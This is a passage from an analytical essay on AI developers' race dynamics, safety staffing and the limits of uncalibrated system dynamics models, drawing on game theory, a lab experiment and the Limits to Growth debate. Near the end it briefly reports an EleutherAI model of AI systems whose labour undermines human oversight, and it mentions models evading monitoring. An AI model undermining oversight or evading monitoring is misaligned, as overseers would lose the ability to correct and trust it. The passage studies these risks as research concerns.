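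*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that, in its model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which companies deploy AI despite expecting a loss. The disagreement probably comes from what a company expects its rival to do. Slowing down makes a company safer if its rival also slows down, but if the rival will go ahead anyway, the company only loses the prize. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment. An accident might therefore slow a race more if the company responsible has to pay for the damage than if the accident only makes everyone more afraid.

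Competition can raise safety spending when a company bears the cost of its own mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that buy access to a language model and compete for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer such errors has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

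The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full value of that work. The main model has only one such supplier, so it cannot show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would correct this. It also assumes that safety investment never makes the product less useful, and it covers frequent, minor errors rather than catastrophes. These assumptions fit work on preventing rude or misleading answers better than research on controlling far more capable systems. Competition could therefore enlarge a developer's customer safeguards team while shrinking its long-term safety research.

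### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to rivals. In it, 338 online participants were paired and played managers of competing companies. In each round they chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending in each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them.

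The winner, or each tied player, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Even at 90%, players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game at that risk, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units.

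The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The results about competition come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

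The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out participants' first choices (p = 0.113). The estimate changed direction for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

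Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. They also kept competition constant, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without a rival. Each player's risk fell only on that player, whereas a catastrophe would also harm competitors. For the two-company model, the results give some support for including a response to a rival's behaviour. They leave it uncertain whether a leader relaxes, which determines how much of company 1's extra safety effort remains.

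### Agreed limits on capabilities

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values being better. Developers could cross a limit once "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity in OpenAI's data has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025.

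On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The same day, Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

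In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate, and Amodei describes it as a "first small step". A company that trained a new frontier model every four months would be waiting about 11% of the time, and its researchers could still use the previous model during the wait.

The six-week delay is more substantial, but a company that delays alone comes under pressure to catch up. In the illustrative model, falling six weeks behind its rival lowers the company's safety share from 14% to 12.5%, while the rival's rises to 15.5%. The safety work done during the delay may still outweigh this loss.

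The game-theoretic papers reach different conclusions about how rivals would respond to such a step. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down if the commitment is credible. With the baseline numbers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a small step by one developer leaves its rivals' speed unchanged, and a large one slows them only partly. A common rule for all developers does much better, and even one that can delay arrival by at most 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

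A limit weakens the race between developers only if it covers the main ways of getting ahead. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal on behalf of Anthropic but objected that its measure, perplexity, ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

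Companies could also worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would help, but less than other proposals. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He suggests also tracking how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. By early December the two companies had exchanged data and objections but had not announced a common limit.

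Pachocki's condition for crossing a limit could affect safety hiring more than the limit itself. If a company may not move on until it can monitor its models, its safety researchers help determine how soon it moves on, so a manager who wants to get ahead has a reason to hire them. Pressure from a rival would then raise $s_i$ instead of lowering it. The same manager would also have a reason to argue for an easy condition, so people outside the company would need to judge whether the company had met it. If each company has to meet the condition itself, each needs a capable safety staff, but if one company's published methods lift the limit for everyone, its rivals can wait for it to do the research.

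## What a model without calibrated data can and cannot show

The small models in the preceding sections use invented numbers, and nobody has fitted them to a real company's records. This hardly matters for some purposes, but it makes the output worthless for others, such as forecasting how many safety researchers a company will have in a given year.

### Four kinds of claim

People use stock-and-flow models to argue that a pattern is possible, that a certain ratio determines which of two patterns occurs, that one policy does better than another over a range of inputs, or that something will happen at a certain time. The release-testing model, in which 100 safety researchers divide their time between testing launches and doing research, can illustrate each of these claims.

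| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern is possible | A surge in releases can cause a collapse that comes years after the surge ends | Plausible loops and one plausible set of numbers |
| A ratio decides between patterns | Above a certain number of releases a year, collapse is certain | Equations to find the ratio, and data to find where a company stands |
| One policy does better over a range of inputs | Adding 20% more researchers leaves more room for error than cutting releases by 20% | The right equations and a range that includes the true values |
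| An event will happen at a certain time | A company's long-term safety research will stop in 2031 | The right equations and measured values for every important input |

To find the ratio, replace the model's numbers with symbols. Let $A$ be the productivity of research (0.01 in the example), $\mu$ the rate at which methods go out of date (0.4 a year), and $w$ the person-years needed to test a release when the stock of methods, $P$, is 1 (10 in the example). With $S$ researchers and $n$ releases a year, the equation becomes

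$$\frac{dP}{dt} = A\left(S - \frac{wn}{P}\right) - \mu P.$$

Setting this to zero and multiplying by $P$ gives $\mu P^2 - ASP + Awn = 0$, which has a real solution only if

$$\frac{4\mu w n}{AS^2} \le 1.$$

With the original numbers, the ratio is 0.96 at six releases a year and 1.44 at nine. An investigator can derive the ratio with algebra alone and use it to identify which quantities to measure, but not to determine whether a particular company is in danger. If $A$, $\mu$ and $w$ could each be as low as half or as high as double the assumed value, the highest sustainable pace could be anywhere from 0.8 to 50 releases a year. OpenAI's pace of about 3.4 launches a year could be above or below that limit.

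In the policy comparison, adding 20% more trained researchers divides the ratio by 1.44, a fall of 31%, while cutting releases by 20% lowers it by 20%. These results hold for every value of $A$, $\mu$ and $w$, but they assume that research output is proportional to research staff. If returns diminish, so that research effort $H$ produces $AH^{\eta}$ a year, the highest sustainable pace grows with $S^{1+\eta}$. At $\eta = 0.5$, 20% more staff raises that pace by 31% instead of 44%, and if $\eta$ is below about 0.22, cutting releases becomes the better policy. Varying the parameters in the original equation would not reveal this, because that equation fixes $\eta$ at 1.

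Whether a collapse is possible depends on which feedback loops the modeller includes, since the trap can disappear if staff learn enough from testing. The model therefore shows that a delayed collapse can happen in a company that works as the equations assume.

### Two forecasts from the same counts

Data on the past may also be too coarse to choose between models. Suppose that there were 300 technical safety researchers worldwide in 2022 and 600 in 2025, roughly as McAleese estimated. If the field grows at a steady rate, it doubles every three years. But its growth could also be slowing towards a ceiling of 1,000, perhaps because few people have the necessary skills. With $t$ in years since 2022, the two curves are

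$$300 \times 2^{t/3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1000}{1 + \frac{7}{3}\times 3.5^{-t/3}}.$$

Both pass exactly through 300 and 600.

| Year | Researchers, steady growth | Researchers, ceiling of 1,000 | Added in the past year, steady growth | Added in the past year, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 378 | 394 | 78 | 94 |
| 2024 | 476 | 497 | 98 | 103 |
| 2025 | 600 | 600 | 124 | 103 |
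| 2026 | 756 | 695 | 156 | 95 |
| 2027 | 952 | 776 | 196 | 81 |
| 2030 | 1,905 | 924 | 393 | 35 |

Midway between the two counts, the curves differ by only about 5%, far less than the disagreement over McAleese's total. Another count of the same quality in 2023 would therefore not have helped choose between them. By 2030, one forecast is twice the other. The ceiling is also a guess. A ceiling of 700 fits the two counts equally well and gives just under 700 researchers in 2030, while a ceiling of 2,000 gives about 1,300.

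Flows distinguish steady growth from slowing growth sooner than the stock does. In 2026 the totals differ by 8%, but over the preceding year steady growth adds 156 people and slowing growth adds only 95. Subtracting one annual count from the next would not reveal this gap of 61 reliably, because if each count has a typical error of 5%, the result has a typical error of about 50 people. Employers' own records of who joined and who left would be far better.

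### The dispute over *The Limits to Growth*

System dynamics researchers have faced this difficulty on a much larger scale. Forrester's *World Dynamics* (1971) and *The Limits to Growth*, which his colleagues published the next year, modelled the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In the books' best-known simulations, growth ends in a steep decline during the 21st century.

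The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's book in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an article by the chemist Ugo Bardi in Resilience, quotes the paper's central charge that "not a single relationship or variable" in the model came from data or empirical studies. Nordhaus told the journalist Oltmans (1974), in an interview in *On Growth*, that until someone checked the model against evidence, it "could refer to an ant colony". He objected that Forrester had assumed population grows faster as people become richer, whereas nearly every study had found the opposite. He also objected that the model had no technological progress, and no prices or political system through which people might respond to scarcity.

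Oltmans also interviewed Forrester, who accused Nordhaus of misreading units and mistaking a function for its derivative. Forrester said the model included technological progress as part of capital, because knowledge accumulates, raises output and decays much as machinery does. Prices determine who gets a scarce resource but cannot create more of it.

Forrester's full reply, *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974), also dealt with population. Resilience quotes its argument that Nordhaus had isolated one relationship, held everything else constant, and then compared it with historical data in which everything else had changed. When Forrester ran the complete model, income and birth rates moved together roughly as they had in the data.

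Forrester was right that a single equation can be a poor guide to what a whole model does. In the model of incidents and safety effort, more problems lead to more hiring, yet for part of each cycle, staff grows while the number of problems falls. Someone who plotted staff against problems could wrongly conclude that more problems do not lead to more hiring. But a rough match between a simulated curve and a historical one does not show that the model has the right causes or answer Nordhaus's question about how people respond to scarcity.

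Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, made a stronger argument when the *Limits* team published a sequel. He built a simple growth model in which limited land and resources make living standards fall, as in *Limits*. He then added steady technological progress and assumed that labour and capital can replace scarce resources to some extent. In that version, living standards rise if technology improves faster each year than a fifth of the population growth rate plus a tenth of the rate at which people use up resources. With population growing by 1% a year and resources shrinking by 0.5%, the threshold is

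$$0.2 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 0.5\% = 0.25\%.$$

The historical rate in developed countries was 1% to 2%. Living standards decline indefinitely just below the threshold and rise indefinitely just above it.

The *Limits* team reported that most of its thousands of simulations ended in collapse. Nordhaus did not consider this evidence that the result was robust, because the team had tried changes such as doubling the supply of resources but had kept the assumptions that made decline inevitable. Defenders reply that some *Limits* scenarios include very optimistic technology and still end in decline. By 1992 Nordhaus was more careful about what he had shown, writing that critics would go too far if they said decline could not happen and that the dispute was "ultimately an empirical matter".

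### Later comparisons with data

Turner (2008) compared about 30 years of data with three scenarios from the original book. The data fitted the "business as usual" scenario, which ends in collapse, better than the scenarios that assume extensive use of technology or a deliberate move to a stable world. This was a real test because the modellers could not have adjusted their 1972 equations to fit later events.

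Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the exercise with a newer version of the model and four scenarios. She published the comparison in a journal as *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021). The data closely fitted all four scenarios, which she called a testament to the model's accuracy. The best fits were a scenario with twice the resources, which ends in a sharp decline, and one with extensive technology, which ends in a moderate decline. These two diverge significantly only after 2020, so the data could not distinguish between them. Agreement with every scenario is good evidence that the equations can reproduce past growth, but it gives almost no information about what follows, just as the counts of 300 and 600 give none about the ceiling.

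Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and calibrated the model. A computer program adjusted 35 of its inputs to match eight series of data, which reduced the overall error by 18%. The recalibrated model again showed a collapse, beginning between 2024 and 2030. But the program had lengthened the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116 and put labour force participation at 102%, and the model matched the data on human welfare less well. Starting the search from twice the usual value for resources led to different inputs and a slightly lower error. Calibration can thus produce impossible values, and several incompatible sets of values can fit about equally well. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, because the data are poorest for resources and pollution, the possible causes of the collapse.

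*Understanding Global Systems Today* takes a more cautious approach to calibration, fitting the model's growth to data from 1995 to 2012 but not assessing overshoot, because accurate data on the world's physical limits do not exist.

Readers tend to be less careful about dates. Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, first calls models "qualitative illustrations of what the future could be", then considers whether the recalibrated curves show an imminent collapse. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post from January 2026, notes that an expected slump had not come, describes running the program to find out why, and concludes that the program can provide only rough guidelines. A chart of safety staffing with years on the horizontal axis would be open to the same misreading, even if a caption called its numbers illustrative.

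### Testing a model

A modeller can find many mistakes before collecting any data. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests of a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications in 1980. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, quotes the view that no model "has ever been or ever will be thoroughly validated". O'Reilly's *Summary of Confidence Building Tests* says that none of the usual tests proves a model valid, but together they can show that it is good enough for its purpose.

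| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check the units | The equations combine quantities consistently | Whether the numbers or causes are right |
| Try extreme conditions | The equations still make sense far from normal | Whether they are accurate near normal |
| Remove a loop | That loop produces the behaviour in the model | Whether the loop exists in a real company |
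| Vary the inputs | The result does not depend on exact values within the range | Whether the range and the equations are right |
| Fit one period and predict another | The model can do more than reproduce data it has already used | Whether it will work after conditions change |

The first test in MIT OpenCourseWare's checklist for student modellers is that both sides of every equation must have the same units. In the release-testing ratio, $4\mu wn/(AS^2)$, all the units cancel. If someone forgot to square $S$, the ratio would have units of researchers, which would expose the mistake. The test would not reveal that research was ten times less productive than the model assumes.

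O'Reilly's *Equation Formulation Tests and the Soap Industry Model* suggests asking whether each equation makes sense when its inputs take extreme values. The model of two competing developers fails this test. In the example, a company 14 months behind its rival has no safety staff, and at 20 months its safety share is minus 6%. The equation needs a floor. Its results are also reliable only for small leads, because a company would probably stop behaving as the equation predicts well before its safety staff reached zero.

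Removing a loop from a model can show whether that loop causes a result. In the release-testing model, a smaller stock of methods makes every release take longer to test. If the work is instead fixed at 6.7 person-years per release, its value in a company at the stable level for six releases a year, a surge to nine releases a year for 2.5 years lowers $P$ from 1.5 to about 1.2, and $P$ recovers fully afterwards. Even a permanent surge would lower it only to 1.0. With the loop in place, the same surge leads to collapse, so the loop is responsible. To test the theory in a company, an investigator should therefore check whether neglecting research makes later releases take longer to test.

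A modeller can test how much the results depend on the inputs by varying them, as the MIT group did in 200 runs of its NASA model with inputs up to 30% above or below their standard values. The range has to be wider if nobody knows the true values to within 30%. The modeller also has to vary the inputs together, because three moderate errors can multiply, as they did in the range of 0.8 to 50 releases a year. To find errors in the equations, the modeller has to try different equations, as Nordhaus did.

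**Predicting another period.** In Turner's comparison, the "business as usual" scenario passes this test up to the early 2000s. The recalibration by Nebel and colleagues cannot be tested this way yet, because they used all the available data to choose the inputs. For safety staffing, a modeller could fit the model to hires from 2023 to 2025 and predict those of 2026. That would be a fair test of the hiring equation, but it would provide little evidence about a tipping point that no company had reached.

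### Does precision hide ignorance or expose it?

Nordhaus thought that people took weak assumptions more seriously when they came from a computer than when someone simply stated them. "Nobody would listen to a foolish man," he told Oltmans, "but we worship at the temple of the foolish computer." In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, written for RAND, Allen (1975) examined the role of quantification in the world models and concluded that Forrester and his colleague Dennis Meadows generally overstated how appropriate their model was.

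Forrester argued that formal models make debate more honest. In ordinary political argument, people start with the conclusion they want and choose assumptions that lead to it. With a model, they have to state the assumptions separately, and a computer then works out the consequences, so opponents can at least agree on what the assumptions imply.

The AI Safety Camp group made a similar defence of its simulation of AI development and regulation. The group found that having to specify each link made unexamined assumptions "visible and uncomfortable", and the list of things its members knew they did not know grew as they worked. This is the opposite of the effect that critics of system dynamics describe, in which putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas makes those ideas look settled. The group also points out that a statement can be specific without being confident.

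This is a good defence of building such models, but a weaker one of showing people their output, because a reader may see only a smooth curve and none of the awkward choices the builders know they made. The group also revised the model when its results looked implausible. That is reasonable for people clarifying their own beliefs, but it means a plausible result is no evidence that those beliefs are true. The group had not yet done a sensitivity analysis when it published the model, because it lacked time and suitable tools. It called this the natural next step and acknowledged that results requiring precise settings would suggest an error.

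AI may make false precision more common by making diagrams easier to produce. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could turn written descriptions into correctly labelled causes and effects. OpenAI's o1 scored 100%, which means its diagrams matched the descriptions, but a description can itself be wrong. The researchers call low-quality models one of the greatest threats to wider use of system dynamics.

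The choice of what to include in a model can also reflect a value judgement. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the norms embedded in the world model's scenarios. The release-testing model also reflects such a judgement, because it treats long-term research as building up the company's methods and testing mainly as taking resources from that research. Someone who thought the best safety knowledge comes from examining real products would draw the feedback loops differently.

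A modeller can reduce the risk of misleading people by publishing the full range of outcomes. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, did this in 2026 with a model of whether people can keep control of advanced AI. The model divides the AI labour that helps build new AI into work that cooperates with human oversight and work that undermines it. With the central inputs, about 25% of the labour becomes uncooperative, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. If cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones half as often as assumed, which is also plausible, the share settles just under 10%. Every good path in the simulations looks almost the same as some bad path, so measured misbehaviour gives only an imperfect warning. The group still concludes that developers invest significantly too little in safety. That conclusion depends on its central estimates or on a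 judgement that the bad outcomes are worth a large effort to avoid, because the present effort would be enough in some of the outcomes within the range.

### The data a staffing model needs

System dynamics has a reputation for being "theory-rich, but data poor", a phrase Schoenberg and colleagues quote. But Resilience quotes Sterman, a leading practitioner, as saying that ignoring numerical data, or failing to use statistics when appropriate, is "sloppy and lazy". The main obstacle to calibrating a model of AI developers is that the companies hold the data and publish little of it.

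| Data | What it would determine | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hires, transfers and departures by role | Hiring and departure rates, training time and moves between safety and capability work | Total staff at some companies, job advertisements, and estimates of safety staff that differ more than tenfold |
| Hours spent on each release | Whether testing takes time from research and whether launches become harder to test | Launch dates and anecdotes about deadlines |
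| Computing power by purpose | The safety share of compute and how it changes under pressure | Total spending at some companies |
| Open safety problems, with the dates on which staff found and fixed them | The delay in noticing problems and how many each researcher resolves | Published safety reports and the incidents that become public |
| Results of old tests on new models and new tests on old models | How quickly safety methods go out of date | Occasional comparisons |

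EleutherAI recommends the measurements in the last row. Running new audits on old models shows how much misbehaviour the original audits missed. Running old audits on new models would show whether a test still detects what it used to, which is direct evidence about $\mu$. Developers would have to preserve old models, tests and working conditions for either comparison.

Headcounts alone cannot replace records of hires and departures. A safety staff stays at 150 if the company hires 30 people a year and loses 20% of the staff, or if it hires 15 and loses 10%. Headcounts can't distinguish these cases while hiring continues, but if it stops, the staff shrinks by about 27 people in a year in the first case and about 14 in the second. Records of transfers matter too, because if ten people move into safety and ten move out, the safety staff may lose its most experienced researchers while its headcount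 stays the same.

Even perfect records would leave departure rates uncertain, because safety teams are small. Suppose a company keeps a team of 15 at full strength and three people leave in a year. The observed departure rate is 20%, but if departures are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 58%. For a team of 200 with 40 departures, the same rate has an interval of 14% to 27%. Estimating a small team's departure rate well would therefore require many years of its records, or pooled records from several companies. Pooling assumes that the companies have similar rates, which the retention figures for OpenAI and Anthropic make doubtful.

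Transparency laws do not fill these gaps. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to disclose how many people work on safety. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to provide adequate staff, money and computing power for managing serious risks, but it sets no amounts and does not require companies to publish what they provide. Incident reports could help calibrate the loop between incidents and safety effort, provided that modelers do not mistake changes in reporting rules for changes in safety.

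Financial disclosures such as Anthropic's IPO filing help estimate the growth rate $g$, but they don't show how much of the growth went to safety.

The measures Kaplan proposed for an agreement between developers would help estimate different inputs. Tracking how capable finished models are and how well they evade monitoring could show how fast safety methods need replacing. Tracking how much AI speeds up research could improve estimates of AI labour, particularly if companies reported safety and capability research separately. None of these measures counts safety researchers or the hours they spend on a launch.

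Companies have some reason to keep detailed staffing data private, since competitors could use it to infer their plans. In its study of Anthropic, METR published conclusions based partly on internal data that stayed confidential. An outside evaluator could likewise calibrate a staffing model on confidential data and publish only the estimated rates, with their uncertainty. Companies could also release the monthly figures a year late, which would make them less useful to competitors but nearly as useful for estimating how long researchers stay, or whether each launch takes more testing than the last.
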